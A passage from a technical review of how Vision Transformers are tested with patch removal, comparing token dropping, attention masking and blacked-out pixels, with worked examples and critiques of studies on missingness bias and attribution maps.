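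Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, drop one token at a time and put it back before dropping the next. A token's influence is the fall in the probability of the correct class when that token is missing. To find photos that a network labels correctly for the wrong reason, they divide the average influence of the tokens outside a box around the object by the average influence of those inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the surroundings matter more. The method is a form of occlusion that removes a patch instead of covering it with a grey square. It can still understate a token's importance when other tokens carry the same evidence.

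### Why the mask has to cover every layer

Graphics processors handle many photos at once, and this is easiest when every photo has the same number of tokens. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) therefore keeps all the tokens and uses attention masking. In every layer, the attention logits for the unwanted tokens are set to minus infinity (in practice, a large negative number is enough). Since exp(−∞) is zero, those tokens add nothing to either sum in the formula.

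When the class logits come from the class token, this masking has exactly the same effect as dropping the tokens before the first layer. In the first layer, the kept tokens have the same queries, keys and values either way, and the masked tokens add zero to both sums, so the kept tokens have identical attention outputs. The feed-forward network and the normalisation treat each token separately, so the kept tokens are also the same in both cases when they enter the second layer. The same argument applies to every later layer. The network still computes the masked tokens, but the class logits don't depend on them.

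Some Vision Transformers have no class token and instead average all the final patch tokens. The masked tokens would then still affect the output through this average. Covert and colleagues point out that the average has to leave them out too.

Masking a patch only in a later layer doesn't fully remove it, because its content has already spread to other tokens. In the three-patch example, suppose every token uses the weights 1, 2 and 1 in the first layer and takes the output as its new value. All three tokens then have a value of 0.55. If the experimenter masks the second patch only in the second layer, the class token averages the other two and gets 0.55, the same as with no masking. Masking it in both layers gives 0.30. Real layers add the attention output to each token's existing value, so the tokens don't become identical, but the second patch's neighbours still contain some of its content.

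*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) uses this difference in a classifier made of two networks. The first selects regions of the photo, and the second classifies the photo from those regions alone. The second network masks attention in every layer, which keeps out information from the unselected regions. Many earlier designs instead mask a network's output features, which may already contain information from other regions.

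The mask also has to be applied before the softmax. In the worked example, the softmax produces weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Setting the second weight to zero afterwards gives 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.15, which is too low because the remaining weights add up to only 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives the correct result, 0.30. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) shows in an appendix that masking before and after the softmax gives the same result once the weights are rescaled this way. The mistake is easy to make because, as Covert and colleagues note, code for Vision Transformers often applies dropout (random zeroing during training) after the softmax.

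### Other ways to blank a patch

To hide a patch from a Vision Transformer, researchers either drop its token or use a method that leaves something in its place.

| Method | What the first layer receives for the patch |
|---|---|
| Token dropping or full attention masking | Nothing |
| Black pixels | The embedding of a black patch, plus the position vector |
| Zeroed embedding | A vector of zeros, with or without the position vector |
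| Learned mask token | A trained vector, the same for every missing patch, plus the position vector |

Setting a patch's token to a vector of zeros doesn't remove it from attention. If a token's key is all zeros, its attention logit is 0 for every query. Since exp(0) is 1, the token still receives a share of the weight, like the black patch in the worked example. In a real network, layer normalisation usually adds a learned constant before the key is computed, so a zeroed token's key isn't zero.

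The blank token also has its own query, so in the first layer it takes in information from the visible patches. From the second layer on, the other tokens can attend to it like any other token. A painted patch can therefore influence the output through all the remaining layers, even if it started with no content.

A patch can be replaced with a learned mask token, the method used in BERT, a language model trained to guess hidden words. This works well if the network was trained with the token, because it can then learn that this vector means "missing". Otherwise, the token is an arbitrary vector. Black patches all have the same embedding, so they also amount to a fixed mask token if the network's training includes many of them, as Covert and colleagues observe.

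They compared several of these methods. The next section covers their results and those of Jain and colleagues, who found that predictions stay more stable when tokens are dropped. Painting over patches is still common. For example, *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) tests explanations of Vision Transformers by setting the 196 patches to zero one by one.

### Regions and maps that don't fit the patches

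Token dropping can only remove whole patches. When a region cuts across patches, Jain and colleagues drop every token the region touches, so the network loses more of the image than intended. The difference can be large for small regions. A square of 14 by 14 pixels contains 196 pixels, but if it lies across a corner where four patches meet, dropping it removes 1,024. The excess is smaller when neighbouring squares are also removed, since they share patches.

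The same happens with superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar colour. Jain and colleagues removed 50 superpixels from each photo. They blacked out the exact regions for a ResNet-50 and dropped all the tokens that overlapped them for a Vision Transformer. The transformer therefore lost more of each photo, which, if anything, put it at a disadvantage in the comparison.

Many attribution maps score single pixels, but a test that drops tokens needs one score per patch. Experimenters usually add up the scores within each patch, but they first have to decide how to treat negative scores. A patch with scores of +5 and −5 gets a total of 0 if the signs are kept and 10 if absolute values are used. Covert and colleagues took absolute values for gradient saliency and SmoothGrad but kept the signs for Integrated Gradients, where the signs should be meaningful.

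They also tried computing the gradients with respect to the patch embeddings instead of the pixels, and this choice could change the results a great deal. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, SmoothGrad had a deletion score of 0.779 with pixels and 0.942 with embeddings. Lower is better, and a random order scored 0.951. Gradient saliency instead improved with embeddings, from 0.860 to 0.808. The paper's main comparison includes only the embedding versions, so SmoothGrad appears no better than random removal there, although its pixel version did as well as layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the strongest existing methods in the comparison. It is therefore worth checking how patch scores were computed when reading a ranking of methods for Vision Transformers.

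Patch-level scores can also be converted to pixel-level scores. *DAVE* (2026) deletes pixels, so it enlarges patch-level maps to the size of the photo with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring scores. The blending, not the explanation method, then determines the order of the pixels within a patch.

Removing tokens also doesn't work with soft masks, whose values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Some explanation methods learn such masks because they adjust them in small steps by following a gradient, but a token can only be kept or removed. Jain and colleagues could therefore run one of these methods, by Fong and Vedaldi, only on a ResNet-50.

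In principle, attention also allows partial removal of a patch. Adding ln(m) to a patch's attention logits multiplies its weight by m. In the worked example, m = 0.5 reduces the second patch's weight from 2 to 1 and gives an output of 0.47, between 0.55 for the full patch and 0.30 for the missing one. But ordinary training doesn't include half-weighted patches, so partial removal could bring back the out-of-distribution problem that dropping patches was meant to avoid.

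### Architectures that need the whole grid

The argument so far applies to the plain Vision Transformer, where every layer attends to the full set of tokens. Many later designs changed this to save computation or to handle detail at several scales. Nishankar and colleagues review the main designs.

- Swin computes attention within small windows and shifts the windows from layer to layer. An attention mask still works inside a window, unless all of its tokens are missing, in which case the formula divides zero by zero. Between stages, Swin also merges each group of four neighbouring tokens into one, and this step needs all four.
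- The Pyramid Vision Transformer shrinks the grid of keys and values before it computes attention. A single key can then contain several patches, so masking it would hide them all.
- MobileViT combines transformer layers with convolutions, which need a number in every cell.
- EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with a cheaper linear version. That version also sums over tokens and could probably do without some of them, but the network contains convolutions as well.

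The original Vision Transformer paper by Dosovitskiy and colleagues included a hybrid, in which a convolutional network processes the photo first and the tokens come from its feature grid. The transformer can still take a smaller set of tokens. However, each token already contains information from the surrounding parts of the photo, so dropping one doesn't remove all the evidence from its region. A mask that starts in a later layer has the same flaw.

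For these networks, an experimenter has to fill the gap with some value at some stage, and the choice of value matters again. These networks are also widely used. Of the seven transformers that Nishankar and colleagues benchmark, only the plain ViT-B/16 has the single attention matrix over all patches that attention rollout requires. Token dropping depends on much the same structure, so results from dropping tokens in plain Vision Transformers may not hold for the others.

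## Experiments comparing dropped tokens with blacked-out pixels

A plain Vision Transformer can process a photo with patches missing, but its predictions may not be sensible. Ordinary training photos have all 196 patches, so a set of 98 tokens is unfamiliar to the model, as black patches are. Jain and colleagues made the case for token dropping in a study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022, which compared a transformer with missing tokens to a convolutional network with black patches. That comparison is harder to interpret because other researchers had found a year earlier that transformers also cope unusually well with black patches.

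### Earlier results with black patches

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, measured how accuracy falls as more of an ImageNet photo is removed. Despite its name, their PatchDrop procedure keeps every token and sets the pixels of the removed patches to zero.

With a random half of the patches black, a ResNet-50 labelled 0.1% of the photos correctly, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a Vision Transformer of about the same size, still labelled 70% correctly. Half a photo therefore usually contains enough evidence to name the object, so lost evidence alone can hardly explain the ResNet-50's failure. The larger DeiT-B reached 37% with 90% of the patches black. The transformers also did much better than the ResNet-50 whether the researchers blacked out the foreground or the background first.

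Naseer and colleagues also compared each network's final features for the intact and the altered photo. With a quarter of the patches black, the correlation was 0.32 for the ResNet-50 and 0.90 for DeiT-B. With three quarters black, the correlations were 0.07 and 0.56. In DeiT-B's attention maps, early layers attended to the whole photo, while later layers attended mostly to the visible patches. This may explain DeiT-B's higher correlations. A token with an attention weight near zero hardly affects the others, so in the later layers blacking out a patch is close to dropping its token.

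This tolerance may not extend to natural obstructions. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (2024) tested networks on photos in which real objects hide part of the target. A Swin transformer had the highest accuracy, followed by convolutional networks, but every network lost accuracy at about the same rate as more of the target was hidden. This result matters less for removal tests, which use artificial squares.

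### How Jain and colleagues set up the comparison

Jain and colleagues compared a ViT-S with 22 million parameters to a ResNet-50 with 26 million. They trained both on ImageNet, using only random crops and horizontal flips as augmentation. For the test, they took every fifth photo in the validation set (10,000 in all) and removed increasing numbers of 16-by-16-pixel patches, blacking them out for the ResNet-50 and dropping their tokens for the ViT-S.

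The experiments removed patches in three orders: random, most salient first, and least salient first. A patch's salience was its average value in the saliency map of a standard ResNet-50. The same patches were removed in the same order for both networks.

Removing patches in the same order for both models keeps the missing content identical, but the saliency ranking comes from a ResNet-50. When the most salient patches are removed first, the ResNet-50 loses patches ranked as important for its own kind of network, while the ViT-S may rely on others. The ranking is also only a rough guide to importance, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, and gradient saliency often does badly in removal tests. The random order avoids both problems.

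### Entropy, changed labels and unrelated labels

Jain and colleagues measured the damage in three ways. One was the entropy of the predicted classes, which falls when the predictions pile up in a few classes:

entropy = − the sum over all classes c of q(c) × log₂ q(c)

Here q(c) is the share of photos that the network assigns to class c. ImageNet has equally many validation photos of every class, so a perfect classifier's predictions would have an entropy of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Suppose black patches make the network assign half of the photos to three classes, in equal numbers, and the rest stay evenly spread. The entropy then falls to about 6.8 bits. If the clean predictions were perfectly even, this 3.2-bit fall would equal the Kullback–Leibler measure of missingness bias in bits.

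The entropy of the ResNet-50's predictions fell steeply as more patches turned black. With a random half of each photo black, its predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The ViT-S's predictions stayed almost evenly spread across classes with half of the tokens missing. This difference appeared in all three removal orders.

Jain and colleagues also counted how many photos kept their original label, because high entropy doesn't show that the predictions are good. A network that guessed at random would also score about 10 bits. The ResNet-50 changed its labels quickly, even when the least salient patches were removed first. The ViT-S kept most of its labels even when large parts of the photo were missing.

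Keeping a label isn't always right either, since a network that ignored the photo would never change its label. If the most important patches are removed first, a network that uses them should change its label at some point. The result for the least salient patches is more informative because those patches are mostly background and the ranking came from a ResNet-50, so removing them should have made little difference to that network in particular.

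The third measure is how closely the new label is related to the old one in photos whose label changed. It uses WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, where "husky" is much closer to "wolf" than to "crossword puzzle". By the time a quarter of the photo (49 patches) was black, most of the ResNet-50's new labels were unrelated to the original ones, while the ViT-S's new labels were still related.

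One example is a photo of a flatworm. Across the three removal orders, the ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle and a cliff dwelling. The ViT-S kept the label "flatworm" for two of the orders and changed it to "sea slug" for the other.

The WordNet comparison slightly favours the ViT-S, because it covers different photos for each network. The ViT-S changed its label on fewer photos, and the labels that change most easily are probably those where two similar classes were nearly tied from the start. A switch from one breed of dog to another would then count as a related label, but it would be weak evidence of how missing patches affect the network. This bias can't explain why the ResNet-50 labelled photos of animals as crosswords.

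### How much of the benefit comes from dropping tokens

The ViT-S in these experiments is a transformer, and its missing patches are dropped from the input entirely. Either difference from the ResNet-50 could explain its advantage. To separate the two, Jain and colleagues also ran the ViT-S with black patches instead of dropped tokens. It still did much better than the ResNet-50 on all three measures, and dropping the tokens improved its results further.

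A large part of the advantage in the main comparison therefore comes from the network rather than the removal method. This agrees with what Naseer and colleagues found using black patches alone. The main comparison helps someone choose between a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S, but someone who already has a Vision Transformer to explain only needs to compare black patches with dropped tokens on that network, where the difference is smaller.

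It is hard to say how much smaller, because Jain and colleagues present nearly all their results as curves and give no number for the extra benefit in the text. The benefit may also vary with the task, since Sridhar and colleagues' brain-scan classifier was also a Vision Transformer, yet its predictions drifted towards "healthy" when patches were blacked out.

Part of the apparent effect of architecture may come from training, because the two kinds of network used the same augmentation but different training recipes. The comparison also lacks a fourth combination, a ResNet-50 with patches left out, because a convolutional network can't run that way.

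### Retraining changes the ResNet-50 but hardly changes the ViT-S

If missing tokens were out of distribution for a Vision Transformer, training with them should change how it responds to them. Jain and colleagues tested this by training new versions of both networks with a random half of the patches missing, again blacked out for the ResNet-50 and dropped for the ViT-S. They adapted the idea from ROAR, but their masks are random, so the shape of the missing area can't reveal the class.

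As patches were removed, the retrained ResNet-50 kept its predicted labels much more often than the original did, while the retrained and original ViT-S behaved almost alike. Jain and colleagues conclude that a removal test on a ViT can use the original network, but a test on a ResNet-50 needs a retrained substitute. Using the original network avoids the risk that a substitute relies on different evidence. It also saves computation, since training one ResNet-50 or ViT-S took them about 20 hours on four GPUs.

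This is the study's best evidence that missing tokens disturb the network little, because it compares each network with itself and so avoids the mismatch between architectures. But the comparison considers only labels, and two networks that assign the same labels could still produce different deletion and insertion curves.

### LIME maps with eight different colours

LIME produces its explanation map from many altered copies of a photo, so any problem with the removal method can also distort the map. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 random masks per photo and fitted its linear model to the logit of the original class.

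They first checked whether the colour of the masked patches affected the map. They used eight colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to either zero or full strength, which includes black and white. For each of the 28 possible pairs of colours, they compared the k highest-ranked patches in the two maps, using the Jaccard similarity:

agreement = patches in both top-k sets ÷ patches in at least one of them

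If two top-20 sets share 10 patches, their agreement is 10 shared patches ÷ 30 distinct patches, or 0.33. Two random sets of 20 out of 196 patches share about two, for an agreement of roughly 0.05. For random sets of 100, the agreement is about 0.34, so a value is hard to interpret without the random level for the same set size.

For the ResNet-50, LIME explanations made with different patch colours agreed only slightly more than random maps did, averaged over the 10,000 photos. Running LIME with black patches and then with white ones would have given two largely unrelated explanations of the same prediction.

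The ViT-S maps agreed perfectly because LIME dropped tokens, so no fill colour entered the calculation. Having one fewer arbitrary choice is a practical advantage, but the agreement isn't evidence that the maps are faithful or that LIME would produce the same map with a new set of random masks. A ViT-S with coloured patches is a fairer comparison with the ResNet-50. Jain and colleagues plot that case but don't discuss it.

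### Can the test recognise a network's own explanation?

The other LIME experiment bears more directly on removal tests. Jain and colleagues removed the top k patches of a map and measured how many photos kept their label. They did this with four maps for each network:

- the LIME map of the network itself
- the LIME map of a network with the same architecture, trained from a different random start
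- the LIME map of the other architecture
- a random map

A working test should rank the network's own map best and the random map worst. On the ResNet-50, all four maps changed the labels at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish the network's own explanation from noise. On the ViT-S, the network's own map changed the labels fastest, followed by the map from the other random start, while the ResNet-50's map and the random map changed few labels.

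The failure on the ResNet-50 could have two causes. Black patches may have changed the predicted labels so easily that the order of removal hardly mattered, or the LIME map itself may have been poor. If each patch is equally likely to be on or off, a typical LIME mask hides about 98 patches, which is enough to make the ResNet-50's predictions mostly unrelated to the photo. A linear model fitted to those predictions would be very noisy.

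Both causes probably contributed. If the test worked properly, a random map would change few labels, as happened on the ViT-S, so the test was clearly at fault on the ResNet-50. The weak agreement between colours suggests that the maps were unreliable too. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment on networks trained with half of the patches missing, the ResNet-50's own map came first. But that training fixes both the map and the test, so we can't tell from this result which had been the larger problem. The results for the ViT-S barely changed.

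LIME also makes its maps by removing patches, which could explain part of its success on the ViT-S. This can't be the whole explanation, because LIME had the same advantage on the ResNet-50 and did no better there than a random map.

Jain and colleagues also tried a method by Fong and Vedaldi, which searches for a small mask that lowers the class score. On the ResNet-50, its maps were as hard to distinguish from random ones as LIME's. Because this method can't work with dropped tokens, the ViT-S comparison uses only one explanation method, applied to different networks. It shows that the test can reject a map from another network, which is easier than ranking several methods on the same network.

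The paper also reports that LIME's maps for the ViT-S and the retrained ResNet-50 looked more sensible, with more of the top patches on the object, but this is evidence only of plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Other networks, fills and photos

In an appendix, Jain and colleagues varied one part of the main experiment at a time. The bias also appeared in VGG-16, Inception-v3, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images, and a ResNet-18, which they compared with the small ViT-T. Replacing black with the average colour, a random colour per photo or a random colour per pixel gave much the same results. A strong blur reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and the researchers could still roughly recognise fully blurred photos.

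The ResNet-50 showed the bias with squares of 14, 28, 32 and 56 pixels, but the bias was weaker with very large ones. This fits the idea that edges cause much of the damage, because a few large squares have less border than many small ones of the same total area. With superpixels, the four LIME maps were again harder to tell apart on the ResNet-50 than on the ViT-S. Removing random superpixels affected the ViT-S more than removing random patches did, probably because the superpixels were larger.

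Two other photo collections gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, enlarged to the usual input size, the ResNet-50 again changed its labels sooner. The other test, which was closer to how someone might use removal in practice, used 21,634 photos of people from MS-COCO, where one photo can have several labels, such as "person", "dog" and "frisbee". Jain and colleagues removed the people and compared the labels for everything else before and after. The ViT-S kept these labels more consistently.

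How a good network should respond is less clear here. A person swinging an arm is evidence for a tennis racket, so the "racket" score may rightly fall when the player disappears. But the researchers kept any region inside another object's box, so the racket itself usually stayed in the photo. The ResNet-50's larger changes are therefore suspicious, though some may reflect real use of context.

All of these variations use the same small transformers. The ViT-S has about a quarter as many parameters as the ViT-B/16, which many papers on explanations use. The light augmentation made the comparison even, but it is also a limitation, because Vision Transformers typically get heavy augmentation, as Naseer and colleagues note. ResNets can benefit from heavy augmentation too, as did the more robust ResNet-50 that Blücher and colleagues tested. With modern training, both the ResNet-50 and a ViT with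 black patches might do better than they did in 2022, which would leave less room for token dropping to help.

### Finding misleading evidence with dropped tokens

Because of the 2022 results, Kang and colleagues used token dropping when they searched for photos that a network labels correctly for the wrong reason. They checked for missingness bias themselves with only eight photos, which a ViT labels correctly with tokens missing and a ResNet-50 mislabels with regions masked. The ResNet-50 labels a corgi as a doormat, for example, and a brambling as a crossword puzzle. Eight selected photos can illustrate the problem but hardly test it, and the comparison again changes the network as well as the removal method.

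Besides the ratio of average token influences outside and inside the object's box, Kang and colleagues use a ratio of maximums:

maximum ratio = largest influence of any token outside the box ÷ largest influence of any token inside it

The maximum ratio is meant to catch cases where a single patch, such as one with a watermark, matters more than anything on the object. The experiments used three ViT-B/16 networks. One had ordinary supervised training. The other two, DINO and MAE, were first trained on photos without labels, and MAE did this by reconstructing missing parts. Excluding 11,221 photos whose boxes covered nearly everything left 26,317 that all three networks labelled correctly and 12,458 that at least one got wrong.

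| Mean ratio | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratio, all three correct | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Average ratio, at least one wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Maximum ratio, all three correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Maximum ratio, at least one wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

DINO relied least on the surroundings in every row, although all three networks have the same architecture. The maximum ratio is generally lower for correctly labelled photos. Kang and colleagues write that the average ratio is too, but in the supervised network and MAE it is higher for those photos.

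The maximum ratio picked out watermarks and, in breast scans, tissue outside the breast. Among the correctly labelled photos, it was highest for "ping-pong ball", "puck" and "space bar" in all three networks. Some of these objects fill only one patch, so players or the rest of a keyboard provide most of the evidence. For a space bar, the box covers only the bar, so a high ratio may reflect how people drew the box more than a flaw in the network.

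To compare their maps with Grad-CAM's, Kang and colleagues removed the 20 tokens each map ranked highest. For the supervised network, the probability fell by 0.20 with their maps and by 0.11 with Grad-CAM's. For MAE, it fell by only 0.08 and 0.04, perhaps because MAE had learned to fill in missing parts. The test favours their method, which ranks tokens by the effect of dropping them. If the test also works by dropping tokens and removes only one, no other map can do better.

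The most influential token lowered the supervised network's probability by only 0.06 on average. Most tokens must have much smaller effects, and ratios of such small numbers are unstable. For the correctly labelled photos, the supervised network's maximum ratio had a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.76.

The ratios can't be checked against known correct answers, so Kang and colleagues compared them with a different method on 4,375 photos from 20 classes. That method adds noise either to the object or to its surroundings and compares the two falls in probability. In 59.5% to 79.5% of the photos, depending on the network and the ratio, the two methods agreed on whether the surroundings mattered more than the object. Two unrelated methods that each judged the surroundings more important in a fifth of the photos would agree on 68% by chance, so this is weak support for the ratios.

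## Whether dropping tokens makes the test cleaner

The experiments on ViT-S favour token dropping, and some researchers now treat the matter as settled. Kang and colleagues, for example, write that an experimenter can discard a transformer's tokens "without causing missingness bias". The case for dropping tokens in a removal test, instead of painting over pixels, rests on five premises:

1. A dropped patch leaves no trace in what the network processes.
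2. A transformer trained on full images handles an incomplete set of patches normally.
3. If predictions stay stable while patches disappear, the removal causes no bias.
4. The output for a partial image shows what the network used in the full one.
5. A result from a Vision Transformer carries over to other classifiers.

### Does a dropped patch leave no trace?

In a plain Vision Transformer, the pixels of a dropped patch can't affect the output, and there is no fill colour to choose. But the gap is still detectable, because every remaining token carries its position vector, and together these vectors determine exactly which patches are missing.

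Dropping tokens makes a transformer completely insensitive to the colour of the mask, but the architecture doesn't guarantee the same for its shape, although *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* claims both. If one attribution map removes a vertical strip of ten patches and another removes a horizontal strip, both leave 186 patch tokens, but with different positions. The shape of the mask could therefore in principle still reveal the class, as in ROAR.

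Covert and colleagues found signs that a transformer can learn to use the shape of the deleted area. Their method, ViT Shapley, trains a second transformer to estimate Shapley values, and they tested it with a version of ROAR. When they retrained the classifier on photos with the top-ranked patches blacked out, several older methods beat ViT Shapley. They suspected that the patches ViT Shapley chose to delete revealed the object's outline, so they retrained again without position vectors. Accuracy then fell fastest with ViT Shapley, at least while few patches were missing.

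This is reasonable evidence of a leak, but removing the position vectors also removes information about how the visible patches are arranged. The new classifier may rely more on texture, for example, which could change the ranking of methods even if there were no leak.

The best defence of token dropping is that the gaps can mislead a network only if it has learned to use them. A network can learn this during ROAR's retraining, but an ordinary ViT has had no such training. The leak is therefore a serious problem when a network is retrained on masks from attribution maps, but probably a small one when the original network is tested.

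### Does a transformer handle an incomplete set normally?

The attention formula works for any number of tokens, but dropping tokens can still give the next layer a mixture that it would rarely have received during training. Suppose the class token gives itself a weight of 4 and each of 196 patches a weight of 1, before the weights are divided by their total. It then keeps 4 ÷ 200, or 2%, of its own attention. With 20 patches left, it keeps 4 ÷ 24, or 17%.

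To measure how much this matters, Covert and colleagues removed random patches from ImageNette photos, Oxford-IIIT pet photos and MURA bone and joint X-rays, which are labelled normal or abnormal. They compared attention masking with several other methods, including black patches, zeroed embeddings and patches from other images. For each method, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ViT-Base's predictions for the full and the partial image.

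Most methods did well with less than a quarter of the patches missing. Beyond that, the predictions of every network without extra training began to diverge, including those with attention masking. Three quarters of a full deletion curve lies in this range, and an insertion curve starts there.

The remedy was to fine-tune a copy of the classifier on incomplete images. For each training image, they drew a number of patches at random, anywhere from none to all of them, and then chose which patches to keep. The copy, called a surrogate, learned to match the original classifier's prediction for the full image:

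loss = average over images and random masks of KL(original's prediction for the full image ‖ surrogate's prediction for the visible patches)

This made a large difference. The surrogate's predictions stayed closest to the original's at every removal level, and its accuracy also fell less. But a surrogate trained with black patches did about as well as one trained with attention masking, so dropping tokens had little advantage on this measure after fine-tuning.

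These results are hard to reconcile with those of Jain and colleagues, whose ViT-S behaved almost the same after training with half of its tokens missing. The choice of measure explains part of the difference. Jain and colleagues counted unchanged labels, while the divergence also reflects changes in confidence. The divergence also favours the surrogate, which was trained to minimise it. However, accuracy showed the same pattern, so the choice of measure can't explain all of the difference.

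The networks and training also differed. Jain and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet, while Covert and colleagues used between about 6,000 and 33,000 images to train their classifiers. Training at a fixed rate of 50% may also do little to prepare a network for classifying images from ten patches. Both findings could be correct for the networks tested, but the ImageNet result is not a reliable guide for a ViT trained on a small medical collection.

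### What fine-tuning does to the test

Fine-tuning makes incomplete images familiar, but it also changes the question the test answers. Covert and colleagues prove that the ideal surrogate outputs the original's average prediction over all the full images that could contain the visible patches:

surrogate(visible patches) = average of original(full image), given the visible patches

The surrogate therefore gives the best estimate of what the original would have predicted, and that estimate can depend on patches the original does not use.

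Suppose a classifier uses only snow, giving "wolf" a probability of 0.90 when there is snow and 0.10 otherwise. A photo shows snow and a sled. Suppose also that 80% of the training photos with a sled contain snow, and half of all training photos do. If the snow is hidden, the ideal surrogate outputs 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74. If the sled is hidden too, it outputs 0.50.

| Order of removal | Original network | Ideal surrogate |
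|---|---|---|
| Snow, then sled | 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.74, 0.50 |
| Sled, then snow | 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.50 |

The table assumes the original network handles missing patches perfectly. The correct map, which ranks the snow first, scores better with either network. But after one removal, the gap between the maps is 0.80 with the original and 0.16 with the surrogate. The sled also appears to matter, since hiding it after the snow lowers the surrogate's output by 0.24.

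A fine-tuned network is therefore more useful for checking the original network than for replacing it. If the two networks give similar curves, the experimenter can use the original with more confidence. If the curves differ, the original may be reacting badly to missing tokens, or the fine-tuned network may be inferring the missing evidence, and the experimenter can't tell which from the curves alone.

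### Do stable predictions show that there is no bias?

A network may keep the same label after patches are removed either because the removal method didn't distort its output or because the photo had more evidence than the label required. Suppose a method always lowers the correct class's logit by 2 and leaves the others unchanged. The label stays the same if that class led the next one by 6, but changes if it led by 1. Counting unchanged labels can therefore miss a bias in photos with strong evidence for the correct class.

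ImageNet-style photos often contain more evidence than a classifier needs. Covert and colleagues found that their networks tolerated missing patches best on ImageNette, which they attribute to its large objects. When a dog fills most of the frame, nearly any random half of the photo shows enough of the dog to identify it.

Jain and colleagues have other evidence besides stable labels, though. Their removal test distinguished the ViT-S's own LIME map from a random one, which wouldn't happen if the network were merely insensitive to missing patches. Together with the even spread of the network's predictions, this is good evidence against a large bias in that network.

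This evidence is weaker for medical images. Sridhar and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know how missingness bias depends on the architecture or the variety of images in a dataset. Medical classifiers also often have a class such as "no tumor", which is the natural answer when there is no evidence of disease, whereas ImageNet has no class for an empty photo. If dropping tokens pushes a brain-scan classifier towards "no tumor", the shift may be an artefact or a sensible response to the missing tissue.

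A useful check is to remove only patches that a doctor has marked as irrelevant, because any shift in the predictions is then harder to attribute to lost evidence. The model may still have been using those patches as context, so the check works best when repeated with several different selections of irrelevant patches.

### Does a partial image show what the network used?

Even a perfect removal method leaves a problem when patches matter only in combination. Suppose patch A shows the front wheel of a bicycle and patch B the back wheel, while C and D show the road. The probability of "bicycle" is 0.90 when both wheels are visible. If only one is visible, the network outputs "unicycle" and the probability of "bicycle" is 0.05.

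Removing either wheel from the full photo lowers the probability by 0.85, so each seems to account for nearly all of it. Adding either wheel to an empty photo changes nothing, so each seems irrelevant. Both results are correct, but they measure a wheel's effect in different surroundings.

| Ranking in the map | Deletion score | Insertion score | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.425 |
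| A, C, D, B | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| C, D, A, B | 0.58 | 0.16 | −0.425 |

The deletion score can't distinguish a map that highlights both wheels from one that highlights only the front wheel, because the prediction collapses as soon as one wheel is removed. The insertion score can. The opposite happened for the husky with snow on both sides, where deletion separated the two maps and insertion didn't. The difference between the insertion and deletion scores ranks the maps sensibly in both cases.

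Shapley values deal with the surroundings by averaging over all of them. If v(S) is the output when only the patches in S are visible and d is the number of patches, patch i gets

φᵢ = (1 ÷ d) × sum over all sets S without i of [v(S with i) − v(S)] ÷ (number of sets of that size without i)

For the two wheels alone, this is ½ × (0 + 0.85) = 0.425 each. Two redundant patches, either of which raises the output from 0.05 to 0.90, also get ½ × (0.85 + 0) = 0.425 each. The scores therefore don't show whether the network needs both patches or only one of them.

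No map with one number per patch can fully describe such a network, however cleanly the experimenter removes the patches. The outputs for partial images can still reveal the combination if the experimenter removes each wheel separately and then both together. But 196 patches have about 10⁵⁹ possible subsets, and a deletion curve uses only 197 of them.

The network may also use different evidence when part of the photo is missing. A classifier that normally relies on a dog's face might switch to its paws once the face is gone. The partial image then shows what the network can use, but not what it used in the full photo. Many researchers in effect define "used" as "would have changed the output if removed". That definition makes the test meaningful for single removals from the full photo, but it is harder to defend near the end of a deletion curve, where each removal starts from a mostly empty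 photo.

### Does the result carry over to other classifiers?

An attribution map describes one network, so a map that does badly on a ViT may still be a good explanation of a ResNet. The LIME maps that Jain and colleagues made for a ResNet-50, for example, did badly on their ViT-S, apparently because the two networks relied on different parts of the photos.

A general claim about an explanation method is more likely to carry over between architectures than a single map is, but the method itself may change. Grad-CAM, for instance, was designed for the feature grids of convolutional networks. To use it on a ViT, Covert and colleagues had to choose a layer that plays the same role, and the two versions they tried gave different scores. Attention rollout has no counterpart in a ResNet.

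They did get consistent results for their own method on four sizes of plain ViT, from Tiny to Large. This is evidence that a result on one plain ViT carries over to another, but not that it carries over to convolutional networks. Explaining a ResNet therefore requires a removal test that works on that architecture.

### Layer masking for convolutional networks

Balasubramanian and Feizi designed such a test in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their method, layer masking, keeps the network's trained weights but carries a mask of visible cells through its layers. For each convolution or pooling layer, it works like this:

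1. Set the hidden cells to zero, then fill those at the edge of the hole with the average of their visible neighbours. Repeat this inwards until the filled band is as wide as the filter.
2. Run the layer as usual.
3. Mark an output cell as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible, and pass this new mask to the next layer.

Near the end, the network averages each feature grid into one number. Layer masking divides this average by the visible share of the grid, so that hidden cells don't dilute the result.

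The filling step, known as neighbour padding, prevents false edges. In the earlier row of fur pixels, it fills the two blackened pixels with 0.6, the brightness of their neighbours, so the edge filter outputs zero everywhere.

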